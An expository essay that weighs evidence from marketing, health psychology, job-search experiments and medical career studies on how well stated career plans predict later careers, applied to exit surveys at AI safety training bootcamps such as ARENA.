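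Market researchers have tried to predict purchases from ratings of purchase intention, and the relationship depends on the product. According to *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, purchases of durable goods rose in a straight line with people's ratings. For branded packaged goods, the relationship seemed to change at a threshold. Until a program has records of its own alumni, it can't tell which pattern its ratings follow or convert an average of 8.7 into a number of jobs.

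### Asking for a probability

The economist F. Thomas Juster (1966) thought that researchers surveying consumers were wrong to ask whether a household planned, intended or expected to buy a car. *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, a chapter of the book in which he reported his experiment, points out that some people answer with what they would like to do. Someone may "definitely plan" to buy within six months if everything works out, even when that is very unlikely.

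Such surveys also missed most of the buyers. If 5% of households say they intend to buy a car and half of them do, those buyers make up 2.5% of all households. If 10% of the other 95% also buy one, that adds 9.5%, so nearly four-fifths of the buyers had said they didn't intend to buy.

Juster instead offered eleven answers, each with a probability, from "no chance, almost no chance" (1 in 100) through "fairly good possibility" (5 in 10) to "certain, practically certain" (99 in 100). These probabilities predicted who would buy a car better than stated intentions did, mainly because they separated the people who had said "no" or "don't know" into groups that later bought at different rates.

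For that reason, a bootcamp should be cautious about relying on Juster's result. Only one person at ARENA 7.0 was not looking for a full-time safety job, so there is almost nobody on the "no" side to tell apart. A probability question would be useful only if it distinguished among the 28 people on the "yes" side, and Juster's result is weaker evidence that it can.

A study of Duke University students is more relevant here because it concerns careers and covers the whole range of probabilities. *Ex ante returns and occupational choice* (Arcidiacono, Hotz and colleagues, 2020) used a survey of 173 male undergraduates from early 2009. The researchers recruited them with flyers around campus and paid them $20 each. Each student gave the probability that he would enter each of six career fields, both with his own major and with each of five others.

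In 2015 the researchers looked the students up, mostly on LinkedIn and in the alumni database. They corrected and added to the results with a follow-up survey in 2016, and in the end knew the occupations of 167 of the 173, four to seven years after graduation. The March 2017 draft of the paper gives these averages, using the probabilities for each student's own major:

| Career field | Probability given in 2009, all students | Share working in it later | Probability given by those who later worked in it | Probability given by those who did not |
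|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 18% | 16% | 35% | 14% |
| Health | 17% | 21% | 42% | 10% |
| Business | 26% | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| Government or nonprofit | 14% | 5% | 30% | 13% |
| Education | 9% | 5% | 12% | 9% |
| Law | 17% | 9% | 39% | 15% |

The last two columns show that the students' answers helped predict their later fields. Men who later worked in health had given that field a 42% chance as students, compared with 10% among men who did not. In every field except education, the men who entered it had given it at least twice the chance that other men had.

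Arcidiacono and colleagues looked most closely at business. Students who gave a 10-point higher probability of working in business were about 8.4 points more likely to do so. With perfectly accurate forecasts the figure would be 10, and the sample is too small to rule that out. The stated probability also explained more of the variation than the student's major did (16% against 12.5%). Some of the seniors already had jobs lined up when they answered, which makes prediction easy, but the figure was still 6.6 points after excluding them.

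The answers were much less accurate as forecasts of how many people would enter each field. The men's probabilities implied that 26% of them would work in business, but 44% did. Government and nonprofit work is the closest of the six fields to a small field that people enter for a cause. The probabilities implied that 14% of the men would work in it, almost three times the actual 5%. The researchers suggest that some of the men in business may still have been planning to move, since the study was about careers ten years after graduation. They also mention a slump in the legal profession after the 2008 financial crisis, which students may not have foreseen.

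The students were also men at one elite university, and the people asking them had no stake in which career they chose. Bootcamp participants are older and know more about the jobs they want, but they are answering the people who trained them. Until a program has compared its participants' stated probabilities with the careers they went on to have, it can rely on those probabilities more for ranking participants by how likely they are to take a job than for estimating how many will take one.

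Manski reports that people turned out to be as willing to answer probability questions as verbal ones, although researchers in the early 1990s had worried that people would refuse to give a number or would only ever say 0, 50 or 100. Respondents used the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5%, with only a moderate cluster of answers at 50. He recommends asking a practice question first, so that people get used to the scale.

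At ARENA 7.0, suppose that the 4 people in hiring processes had each put their chance of a safety job within a year at 60%, the 14 who were applying at 25%, 10 who were planning to apply at 15%, and the part-time researcher at zero. The expected number of jobs would be

4 × 0.60 + 14 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.15 = 7.4

or about a quarter of the cohort. The percentages are invented, but they are consistent with the 97% that ARENA could report.

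### What the last day does to the answers

Participants have reasons to sound committed. One of ARENA's two main criteria for admission is how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development. Someone admitted partly on that basis would find it awkward to tell the same staff five weeks later that they had changed their mind, especially if they hoped for a reference. ARENA's reports don't show how much this affects the answers. A program can reduce the problem by having someone outside the team collect the survey and give staff only the totals. It shouldn't make the survey fully anonymous, because then it couldn't match participants' plans to their later jobs.

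Plans stated on the last day may also reflect enthusiasm that later fades. ARENA 7.0 participants rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10 on average, and 21 of the 29 gave it a 10. They had spent the final week on their own projects, heard career talks from people at safety organizations, and spoken one-to-one with alumni who had found jobs. One participant wrote that the more time they spent in the field, the surer they became that it was the best place for their energy, and added that "the community is awesome." These may be sound reasons to choose a career, but the same person may feel differently after several weeks at home and a few job rejections. Asking again then would show how much of the enthusiasm had lasted.

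Asking people about their plans can also change what they do. Morwitz and colleagues (1993) found in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* that people who were asked once whether they intended to buy a product were more likely to buy it afterward. Asking repeatedly made people with weak intentions less likely to buy.

Chandon and colleagues (2005) studied a related effect, in which asking people about their intentions makes them act more consistently with the intentions they already had. To measure it, they had to estimate the intentions of people they hadn't asked, using a method they describe in an article for MarketingProfs. They followed the purchases of two similar groups of consumers and surveyed only one. From the surveyed group they learned how intentions varied with people's characteristics and past behavior, and they used this to predict intentions in both groups. They then compared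 the correlation between predicted intentions and purchases in each group. Across three field studies, it was on average 58% higher in the surveyed group.

For a training program, this is mostly harmless, and it helps if an exit survey prompts a few people to send applications they would otherwise have put off. The effect on jobs is probably smaller than the effect on purchases, because getting a job also depends on an employer's decision. Asking about plans matters more when a program compares its participants with people it turned away. If it asks only the participants, the questions may cause some of the difference between the groups, so it should ask both groups or neither.

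### Five questions for an exit survey

A program could replace the usual question about plans with these five questions, which take a few minutes to answer. The program's existing definition of "a job in AI safety" should appear at the top of the form.

1. *What is the furthest stage you have reached with any job in AI safety: accepted an offer, received an offer, had an interview, sent an application, or none of these? When did that hiring process begin?* This asks for facts, which are more reliable than forecasts. Because each person chooses one stage, nobody is counted twice, and the date identifies jobs that were already on the way before the program started.

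2. *If someone offered you a full-time job in AI safety today, at the pay you would normally expect, would you take it?* Manski distinguishes this kind of question from a prediction, much as "whom would you vote for today?" differs from "whom do you expect to vote for?" It shows how many people want the work, whatever their chances of getting it.

3. *What is the percent chance that you will apply for at least one such job in the next three months?* If participants give high chances here and few of them apply, the program may be able to help with reminders or deadlines. If most of them apply and few get jobs, it needs to look at their skills or at the job market.

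4. *Think about what you will mainly be doing a year from today. Divide 100% among these: a full-time job or grant in AI safety lasting more than six months; shorter or part-time safety work; another fellowship or a doctorate in AI safety; work on making AI more capable; anything else.* The average for the first option is the program's forecast. Having to divide a fixed total, as the Duke students did, reminds people of the other things they might end up doing and makes it easier to admit to them.

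5. *What is most likely to stop you from working in AI safety?* The program can act on the answers at once. Someone who writes "my visa runs out in June" needs a lawyer or an employer abroad, and someone who writes "I can't afford three months without pay" needs a grant.

Participants should also answer the second and fourth questions on the first day. Someone who arrives with a 60% chance of a safety job and leaves with a 65% chance would look like a success if surveyed only at the end, even though they had most of that chance before the first class.

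## How far intentions carry into action

Psychologists have checked people's intentions against their later behavior in hundreds of studies, mostly about health. People say whether they mean to exercise, eat better or go for a cancer screening, and the researchers later find out who did. Psychologists call the shortfall between intention and action the intention-behavior gap. These studies are a useful starting point for judging career plans because they cover so many people, although hardly any of the studies involve an employer.

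### From beliefs to intentions

Many of the studies start from the theory of planned behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, people do what they intend to do, as far as they are able. Their intention is stronger if they like the idea (attitude), if people who matter to them would approve (norms) and if they think they could manage it (perceived behavioral control). A good bootcamp can change all three. Participants may discover that they enjoy research, spend five weeks with people who admire it, and finish a project they would have thought beyond them.

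*Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) explains that people can carry out an intention only if they have actual control over the behavior, and applicants don't control whether an employer hires them. Psychologists also distinguish goal intentions, such as getting fit, from behavioral intentions, such as exercising five times a week. "I plan to work in AI safety" is a goal intention, while "I will apply for three safety jobs by the end of March" is a behavioral intention. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) notes that almost all studies correlating intentions with behavior are about behavioral intentions. The psychological evidence therefore bears more directly on whether people apply than on whether anyone hires them.

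### What a correlation leaves out

In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), which together covered 422 studies and 82,107 people. Sheeran and Webb give the average correlation between intention and later behavior as .53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behavior that intentions account for, about 28%. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, averaged six meta-analyses covering 465 studies and got a lower average correlation of .42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

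Neither figure is the share of people who do what they intend. The same correlation can go with quite different rates of follow-through, and the same rates can produce quite different correlations:

| Hypothetical group | Intend to act | Intenders who act | Non-intenders who act | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half intend to act and half do | 50% | 76.5% | 23.5% | .53 |
| Half intend to act, follow-through as in health studies | 50% | 53% | 7% | .50 |
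| 28 of 29 intend to act, follow-through as in health studies | 97% | 53% | 7% | .17 |

According to Prestwich and colleagues, Sheeran's review of research on exercise, condom use and cancer screening found that a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not, while a median of 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. So intention and behavior can correlate at about .5, which psychologists call large, even when nearly half of the people who intend to act don't.

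The last group resembles ARENA 7.0, where 28 of 29 participants had or wanted a full-time safety job. Its members follow through exactly as often as those in the group above, but the correlation falls from .50 to .17 because the group has almost no non-intenders for comparison. A program that finds a weak correlation between its exit survey and later jobs should check what share of the intenders followed through before concluding that its participants are unusually unreliable.

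### Who makes up the gap

Most of the people who depart from their intentions in health studies are intenders who do not act. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013) pools ten studies of whether 3,899 people met public health guidelines for exercise:

| | Met the guidelines | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 42% | 36% |
| Did not intend to | 2% | 21% |

Of the people who intended to exercise enough, 36 ÷ 78, or 46%, did not. Only about 9% of the others exercised enough anyway.

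Some of this asymmetry is arithmetic. If 78% of people intend to do something and 44% do it, the intenders who fail must outnumber the non-intenders who act by 34 percentage points, whatever the psychological causes. When few people have the intention, the non-intenders who act can be the larger group, as with Juster's car buyers, most of whom had said they did not plan to buy. Exit surveys are much more like the exercise studies, since nearly everyone says yes. A forecast based on an exit survey is therefore likely to be too high unless the program allows for the intenders who will not follow through.

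### When someone tries to raise intentions

A correlation between intention and action doesn't show how much a program would gain by strengthening people's intentions. Someone who runs every morning intends to run next week and probably will, but habit may explain both the intention and the running. In Conner and Norman's 2025 review, the average correlation fell from .42 to .22 when researchers took past behavior into account.

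To test whether strengthening people's intentions changes their behavior, researchers randomly choose some people to receive a message or a course, check that it strengthened their intentions, and then compare their behavior with that of the people who were not chosen. Webb and Sheeran collected 47 such experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behavior by 0.36.

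The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. At d = 0.66, the average person in the treated group has a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group, and at d = 0.36, the average treated person does more of the behavior than about 64% of the untreated group.

Suppose that without a program, half of a group would plan to enter a field and 20% would enter it. If intention and behavior both follow a bell curve and the program had the same effects as the average experiment, about 75% would plan to enter the field and about 32% would enter it. The exit survey would show a gain of 25 percentage points, about twice the 12-point gain in the share who enter the field.

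The experimental results are close to what the correlations would predict. If a correlation of .53 were entirely causal, raising intentions by 0.66 would raise behavior by 0.66 × 0.53 ≈ 0.35, almost exactly what the experiments found. Many psychologists nevertheless take these results to mean that intentions affect behavior less than the correlations suggested.

A better reason for doubt comes from 15 other experiments that Conner and Norman report from the same meta-analysis. The treatment hardly changed intentions in these experiments, but behavior still rose by 0.20. Some of the 0.36 rise in behavior in the first set therefore probably had causes other than changed intentions, such as people learning how to perform the behavior. Compared with these 15 experiments, the first set had an extra 0.59 in intention and an extra 0.16 in behavior, or 0.27 for each unit of intention. This comparison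 is crude because the experiments differed in other respects.

Later reviews of exercise and diet disagree about the size of the effect. Rhodes and Dickau published one in 2012, and McDermott, Oliver and colleagues (2016), in *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour*, published another:

| Review | Behavior | Rise in intention (d) | Rise in behavior (d) | Second figure ÷ first |
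|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | Many kinds | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | Exercise | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| McDermott and colleagues | Exercise and diet | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

All three reviews include only experiments that succeeded in changing intentions. Conner and Norman report an average rise of only 0.34 across 70 treatments designed to change intentions, whether or not they succeeded. They also report that behavior responded more in experiments that followed people for less than about 12 weeks, and a career change usually takes longer than that.

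A rise in participants' intentions between the first and last day of a program is thus some evidence of a later effect on their careers, but a smaller one. This assumes the rise is real, and ARENA's before-and-after ratings, unlike the experiments, have no comparison group to help check that.

### What narrows the gap

Intentions predict behavior much better when they last. Across seven studies of physical activity, the correlation between intention and behavior was .60 among people whose intentions were stable and .27 among those whose intentions shifted. In another study, intentions to eat healthily that had held steady for six months predicted people's diets six years later.

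Stable intentions are more likely to be carried out, partly because someone who changes their mind in the third week has no intention left to carry out. A program that asks about plans on the last day and again two months later can give more weight to people whose answers haven't changed. Asking people on the last day how certain they are is a poorer substitute. In a study of eight Covid precautions that Conner and Norman describe, stronger intentions predicted behavior better, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how stable the intentions were and how they ranked against people's other goals.

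Control also helps, though less than the theory might suggest. Hagger, Cheung and colleagues pooled 36 tests of whether people act on their intentions more when they feel in control. One unit of intention went with 0.56 units of behavior when perceived control was high and 0.42 when it was low, and the margins of error overlapped. But people may feel more control than they have. For example, someone may be confident of getting a research job because they have never seen how many people apply. Several studies have found that people in poorer circumstances act on their health intentions less often, perhaps because they have less time and money to do so. Participants who can't afford months without pay while they apply for jobs are probably also less likely to act on their career intentions.

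Past behavior helps predict what people will do, beyond what their stated intentions show. Experience at first makes people more likely to act on their intentions, because they know what they are committing to. After a certain point, they act more from habit and their intentions matter less. Few people change careers often enough to do it by habit, so more experience should mostly make program participants more likely to follow through. A participant who has already applied for safety jobs, or has done some unpaid safety research, has a more believable plan than one who discovered the field five weeks ago.

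Announcing a plan can make people less likely to carry it out. Sheeran and Webb cite research in which people followed through less often on intentions tied to an identity they wanted when others had noticed those intentions, apparently because they already felt like the person they meant to become. This could plausibly happen in a cohort whose members introduce each other as AI safety researchers, though nobody seems to have tested it there.

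### If-then plans

The best-tested way to help people act on an intention is to have them decide in advance when, where and how they will do so. Psychologists call this an implementation intention, and it usually takes the form "if X happens, then I will do Y." A bootcamp graduate might write, "If it is Tuesday and I have finished dinner, then I will open the job list and start one application."

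The plan seems to work by making the person quicker to notice the chosen moment and the response more automatic. Prestwich and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could collect a coupon from a nearby room. Half planned how they would collect it, and half planned how they would spend it. In the first group, 80% collected the coupon, compared with 50% in the second.

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a meta-analysis of 94 tests, found that such plans improved goal achievement by d = 0.65. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome, which puts the older average near the top of the range. Gollwitzer devised the technique, so the review isn't independent. The effects were larger when people rehearsed their plans, used the if-then form and were highly motivated.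 Most people finishing a bootcamp are highly motivated, and writing a plan takes ten minutes.

### Job-seekers who made a plan

*Bridging the Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Abel, Burger and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on planning and job search with 1,097 unemployed people aged 18 to 35 in South Africa. One group attended a 90-minute government workshop on looking for work, a second attended the workshop and also completed a detailed weekly plan, and a third did neither. The plan set out what participants would do each day, where and how, and ended with weekly targets.

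Over the next 12 weeks, the planners sent about 15% more applications than people who had only attended the workshop. They spent no more time looking for work, but they relied less on friends and family and responded to more advertisements. They also received 30% more job offers and were 26% more likely to be employed. These figures are relative, so if 20% of the workshop-only group were employed, about 25% of the planners would be.

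People who have just made a plan may describe their own behavior too favorably, so the researchers also texted everyone about a real vacancy, using a number nobody could connect with the study. The planners were 11% more likely to apply than the workshop group and 27% more likely than those who had received neither.

Even so, the planners fell far short of their targets. They aimed to send nearly 8 applications a week, but before the experiment, participants sent about 4.4 a month. If the comparison group continued at that rate, the planners' 15% increase would have brought them to about 5 a month.

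Weekly reminders made people more likely to remember their targets, but neither the reminders nor nominating a friend to encourage them improved the results. Prestwich and colleagues cite a study in which 70% of the women who had meant to examine their breasts, but had not, said they forgot. People without a job, by contrast, don't forget that they need one, so a program that wants its graduates to apply may do more good by helping them plan specific applications on the last day than by emailing them afterward.

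### Teachers who plan to quit

Planning to quit a job is more like planning a career change than planning to exercise is. *The Turnover Intention–Behaviour Link* (Wong and Cheng, 2020) combined 152 samples with 216,093 employees in 18 countries and found that the relationship between wanting to quit and quitting varied widely. It was stronger in countries where people accept large differences in power, such as China and Malaysia. Wong's university, HKUST (2021), says this is presumably because employees there keep quiet about their dissatisfaction. If so, those who speak up despite the risk are more likely to mean it. Bootcamp participants take no such risk when they tell the organizers that they want to work in the field.

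In *Comparing Turnover Intentions and Actual Turnover in the Public Sector Workforce*, Nguyen, Bettini and colleagues used national data on 102,970 American public school teachers. Education Week (2022) reports that 34% of those who said they would leave the profession as soon as possible had left by the next year, compared with 7% of other teachers. The first group was about five times as likely to leave, but two-thirds of them stayed. RAND's *Will Teachers Quit?* (2022) found that about the same share of teachers who intended to leave did so, and a lower share of principals, about a fifth.

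The shortfall is larger than for exercise, but the wording of the question may partly explain this. "As soon as possible" sets no date, so a teacher who is still looking for another job a year later has not abandoned the plan. Harbatkin and Nguyen (2023), in *The relationship between teacher intentions, turnover behavior, and school conditions*, followed teachers in Michigan for longer. About 30% of those who planned to leave their school did so within a year, and nearly two-thirds within three years.

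Of the teachers who meant to leave education or retire, only 18% had done so by the third year. Another 54% had moved to a different school or to a job in public education outside the classroom. A training program could see the same pattern if graduates who planned to do safety research took jobs in AI policy or went back to software engineering at a different company. Whether the program counted their plans as fulfilled would depend on how broadly it had defined a career move.

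Whether teachers acted on their plans also depended on the job market. Planning to transfer raised the chance of leaving the school within a year by 27.5 percentage points for teachers of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, by 22 points for special education teachers and by 16 points for others. Schools find it hard to fill posts in the first two areas, so those teachers had more places to go.

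### Why a career move could go either way

In some ways a career plan should be easier to carry out than a plan to exercise. Exercise has to continue week after week, whereas entering a field takes only one successful application. Someone who fails in March can try again in June, and judging by the Michigan figures, many do. The stakes are also higher, and people who have taken five weeks off for a bootcamp have already shown they will give something up for the plan.

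In other respects, acting on a career plan should be harder than acting on a plan to exercise. An employer can turn down an applicant, while a person who wants to go running doesn't need anyone's approval. Career changers also often have a decent job to go back to.

The psychological evidence gives some reason to expect that most participants who plan to apply will do so, especially if they have already started. It is little help in predicting how many will be hired.

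## Career plans compared with later careers in science and medicine

In science and medicine, researchers have asked people which career they planned and checked years later what they were doing. These plans depend on examiners, employers and a limited number of posts, unlike most of the plans in the health research.

They also let a researcher calculate how many of the people who planned a career went on to have it, and how many of the people who now have that career had planned it. The two figures can differ widely, and a program that follows only the participants who said they planned the career can't calculate the second.

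### Science: plans without outcomes, and outcomes without plans

In 1988 a national survey asked American eighth-graders, aged 13 or 14, what work they expected to do at age 30. According to the University of Virginia, Robert Tai and colleagues (2006) studied 3,359 of them who had earned college degrees by 2000. Pupils who expected to work in science were twice as likely as the others to earn a degree in the life sciences. Live Science's *U.S. Leadership in Science May Depend on 8th-Graders* reports that they were three times as likely to go into the physical sciences or engineering.

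So even a career guess made at 13 has some value in predicting the next twelve years. But the ratios don't show how many pupils followed through. If 5% of the other pupils took a degree in the physical sciences or engineering, then only 15% of the would-be scientists did. The sample also excludes everyone who didn't finish college, and a degree comes several steps before a job in science.

Career plans can change a lot even among people already training to be scientists. Roach and Sauermann (2017), in *The declining interest in an academic career*, surveyed doctoral students at 39 American research universities over the course of their degrees. Of these students, 55% stayed interested in an academic research career, 25% lost interest entirely and 15% were never interested. About 80% started out interested, and nearly a third of those changed their minds before they reached the stage of applying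 for faculty jobs. Some may have been put off by what they heard about the job market. The study measured interest at the start and end of the period, so it can't show who became a professor.

*A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience* (2024) asked people in their later jobs to recall what had interested them years before. Most recalled starting their doctorates with an interest in academic research. When grouped by current job, each group recalled being most interested in that kind of job by the end of the doctorate. This pattern could arise because plans get more accurate with time or because people adjust their memories to fit their careers.

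Undergraduate research programs are closer to a short fellowship. Students spend a summer or longer on a research project, and the organizers hope some will go on to a doctorate. A good test would compare each student's plan at the end of the program with what they enrolled in afterward, but evaluations have tended to measure only one of the two.

*Underrepresented Minority High School and College Students Report STEM-Pipeline Sustaining Gains* (2014) compared the plans of 91 students before and after a summer program at Loma Linda University. The share who intended to take an ordinary medical degree fell from 55% to 26%, as many now preferred a degree that included research or public health, but the data end on the program's last day. *Examining Undergraduates’ Intentions to Pursue a Science Career* (2025), on a national biomedical training initiative, also measured intentions as its outcome.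 *Factors associated with applying to graduate/professional degrees* (2025) looked at applications and found that students who had done undergraduate research were more likely to apply to graduate programs. It recommends that future studies compare applying with enrolling.

Other evaluations have recorded whether students enrolled in graduate school. Arruda, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *BUILDing pathways to health-related research careers in biomedical and behavioral sciences*, followed students for up to six years after graduation to see who entered doctoral programs. *Bruins-in-Genomics* (2022) traced alumni of a UCLA summer program in computational biology through surveys and web searches. Of the 92 who had graduated and whose careers the researchers could find, 69 (75%) were in graduate school. The researchers had career data for about 85% of participants, so if none of the missing people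 had enrolled, the rate would be about 64%. This is a useful base rate for such programs, but we can't tell from it whether the students who planned on graduate school were the ones who went.

A follow-up can also come too soon. *Medical students’ research productivity and career preferences* followed medical students for two years after they started a research project. In that time, 36 of them (9%) registered for a doctorate, and another 127 (34%) were still planning to. It was too early to tell how many of those 127 would eventually register.

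### Why medicine has better records

Doctors are much easier to follow than scientists because they have to register before they can practice. In Britain, the registration body gave researchers the addresses of every new doctor. Australia's register is public and shows the postcode of each doctor's main workplace. Researchers can find graduates on the register by name and year of graduation, then link each entry to the survey the graduate filled in as a student. Williams, Gonzalez-Chica and colleagues (2023), in *Undergraduate rural medical training experiences and uptake of rural practice*, found 234 of 241 former students (97%) this way, without surveying them again.

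Medical training also gives researchers a stable group to study, because almost everyone who had a plan is still in the profession ten years later. Graduates follow much the same route, too. New British doctors rotate through general hospital posts and then compete for a place to train in one specialty, so nearly all of a year's graduates have to choose one at about the same time.

With records like these, medical researchers have less need to rely on stated intentions. Pillen, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Rural Clinical Training for Australian Medical Students*, reviewed 43 studies of whether training students in the countryside leads them to work there. In 33 of the studies, researchers looked at where the doctors practiced, and in only 6 did they look at where the doctors wanted to practice. AI safety has no register, so its programs would have to find each graduate individually.

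### Asking again as the decision gets closer

The largest comparison of plans with careers is *Medical graduates’ early career choices of specialty and their eventual specialty destinations* (Goldacre, Laxton and Lambert, 2010), by a research group at Oxford. The researchers surveyed 15,759 doctors who had qualified in five different years between 1974 and 1996. One, three and five years after qualifying, the doctors named the specialty they wanted, and the researchers compared each answer with the doctor's job at ten years.

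The group later published separate results for surgery, in *Early career choices and successful career progression in surgery in the UK* (Goldacre, Laxton and colleagues, 2010), and for neurology, in *Junior doctors’ early career choices do not predict career destination in neurology* (Barat, Goldacre and Lambert, 2019). *Aspirations to become an anaesthetist* (2017) uses the same kind of data for anesthesia. The table shows what share of the doctors who made each specialty their first choice were working in it about ten years after qualifying.

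| First choice | Named in year 1 | Named in year 3 | Named in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any specialty (1993 and 1996 graduates) | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| General practice (1993 and 1996 graduates) | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| Psychiatry (1993 and 1996 graduates) | 75% | 92% | 97% |
| Surgery | 60% | 78% | 89% |
| Anesthesia | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Neurology | 39% | 63% | 87% |

The neurology row includes doctors who ranked neurology equal first with another specialty, while the other rows count only doctors with a single first choice. If the first row also included doctors who had tied choices or wanted no medical career, its figures would fall to 54%, 70% and 83%. The results come from questionnaires, and the researchers learned the later careers of only about 64% of the doctors they had surveyed in the first year. If doctors who gave up their first choice were less willing to reply, the true figures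 are lower.

Plans became more accurate in every specialty as the doctors got closer to choosing, but the doctors may not have become much better at predicting. By year 5 most of them had started training in a specialty or were about to, so many were describing the path they were already on, like the ARENA participants who had confirmed jobs before the bootcamp began. People with poor prospects in their first choice had also switched to other specialties. Between years 1 and 5, the share naming surgery as their first choice fell from 27% to 18.5% among men and from 10% to 5.6% among women. A doctor who planned to be a surgeon, failed to get a surgical training post in year 4 and switched to radiology would be counted as a failed plan in the first column of the table, but might be counted as a successful one in the last.

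The doctors also reported whether they had made up their minds. In year 1, 28% of the 1993 and 1996 graduates said "definitely," and 74% of those ended up in the specialty they had named, compared with about half of the others. So asking about certainty can help predict later careers, at least where most people feel free to admit that they are undecided. It would help less on an exit survey where nearly everyone claims to be sure.

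It was even more informative to ask what else people were considering. Goldacre and colleagues divided the year-1 answers by how surgery ranked:

| Place of surgery among the doctor's choices in year 1 | Doctors | Later worked in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Only first choice | 2,201 | 60% |
| Equal first with another specialty | 212 | 27% |
| Second or third choice | 465 | 12% |
| Not mentioned | 11,128 | 0.9% |

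Someone who liked surgery and another specialty equally was less than half as likely to become a surgeon as someone who wanted only surgery. On a typical exit survey, both would say they planned to be surgeons. A bootcamp could tell them apart by asking participants to rank up to three careers they are seriously considering.

Women also entered their planned specialty less often than men with the same plan. Among doctors whose only first choice in year 1 was surgery, 64% of the men and 48% of the women became surgeons. The gap between men and women across all specialties was smaller among later graduates. The surveys can't distinguish women who changed their minds from women who met obstacles. A program that applied the average rate to everyone would overestimate some participants' chances of following their plans, without knowing why.

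Evidence from Australia also suggests that plans stated at the end of training predict careers better than plans stated at the start. *Intention mutability and translation of rural intention into actual rural medical practice* (2021) used surveys of 547 graduates in Western Australia, who had said at both the start and the end of medical school whether they wanted to work in the country or the city. Those who chose the country both times had nearly seven times the odds of working there as those who chose the city both times. Graduates who had changed their minds were more likely to be working in the setting they chose at the end than in the one they chose at the start.

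### Plans to work in the country

The closest medical equivalent to a bootcamp is a placement meant to interest students in working in rural areas, where doctors are scarce. The organizers want to influence students' careers, the students have chosen to take part, and they report their plans in an exit survey. Graduates of a full medical degree are less comparable to people leaving a bootcamp because their training takes years.

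At the University of Adelaide, some students spend 36 weeks of their fifth year in rural general practices and hospitals. Williams and colleagues compared the exit surveys of students who did so from 2013 to 2018 with the places where they were working in 2020, one to six years after graduating:

| Answer on the exit survey | Students found on the register | Working in a rural area |
|---|---|---|
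| Preferred a regional, rural or remote location | 100 | 24 (24%) |
| Preferred a major city or urban center | 129 | 3 (2.3%) |

The preference was a strong predictor. Students who had it were about ten times as likely as the others to be in rural work, but 76% of them were not. Counting all 100 as future rural doctors would have overestimated the number by a factor of about four.

The survey also asked whether the placement had increased students' interest in a regional or rural career, and 90% agreed. Williams and colleagues found no clear relationship between students' answers and where they later worked. They could have missed a moderate one, since the sample included only 27 rural doctors and, as with ARENA's total of people who have or want safety jobs, hardly anyone had given the other answer.

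Students' responses to six statements about whether they could see themselves in rural practice were a better predictor. The statements covered, for example, whether they had the necessary skills and whether thinking about rural practice made them anxious. Each extra point on the 24-point range raised the odds of rural work by about 31%. Students with a rural background were also more likely to be working in a rural area (19%, compared with 8% of the others).

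*Rural Health Workforce Development Through the AHEC Scholars Model* (Bruno, O'Shaughnessy and Taylor, 2026) covers a less intensive program in Indiana. Over two years, students of medicine, nursing and other health professions did 80 hours of online modules and 80 hours of community work alongside their degrees. Their agreement that they would practice in a rural community rose from 3.02 to 3.67 out of 5 during the program. A year later, 402 of the 422 graduates answered a follow-up survey, and 24.6% of those who gave a location said they worked in a rural area.

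Intention at the end did go with rural work. Bruno and colleagues report the link as a chi-square of 20.4 for 361 people, which can be turned into a correlation:

√(20.4 / 361) ≈ 0.24

That is about half the average in the health studies. Because the study had no comparison group, it doesn't show whether the rise in intention led anyone to take a rural job. Students who had grown up in rural areas were already more inclined toward rural work at the start, and 35% of them were doing it a year later, compared with 13% of the other students.

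In both programs, some graduates could not yet have acted on their plans. New doctors in Indiana go on to a residency, usually in a city, and many of the Adelaide graduates were still in training. They may have kept their plans while working elsewhere. *The Impact of Rural Clinical Placements on Medical Students’ Career Choices* (2026), a systematic review, cites a study in which only 6.3% of students who had wanted to work in rural areas preferred the city a year later. Similarly, if an AI safety program's graduates usually need a doctorate or another fellowship first, the program should expect few of them to hold safety jobs at its one-year follow-up.

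### Broad plans and narrow ones

For any one group of people, a broad plan is by definition easier to carry out than a narrow one, because more jobs would fulfill it. Of 94 doctors who made neurology their first choice in year 1, 37 became neurologists and 29 became hospital physicians of another kind, such as cardiologists. The share who carried out their plan is therefore 39% if the plan is counted as neurology and 70% if it is counted as becoming any kind of hospital physician.

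Comparing different groups is harder. Neurology, a small specialty named by about 1% of new doctors, has a figure of 39%, well below the 60% for surgery as a whole. A lack of commitment doesn't seem to explain the low figure. In year 1, 20% of the doctors who chose neurology said their choice was definite, compared with 13% of those who chose other physician specialties. Barat and colleagues point to competition, citing four candidates for each neurology training post in 2016.

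Ophthalmology is also a small specialty, but *Career choices for ophthalmology made by newly qualified doctors* (2008) found that 64% of doctors whose only first choice in year 1 was ophthalmology were working in it seven or ten years after qualifying. This was slightly higher than the figure for surgery, the much larger group that includes ophthalmology. People who choose such a specific career so early may be unusually determined, which could make up for the smaller number of posts. So a program can't assume that a participant who wants to do one particular kind of safety research is less likely to end up in the field than someone who would take any job in it.

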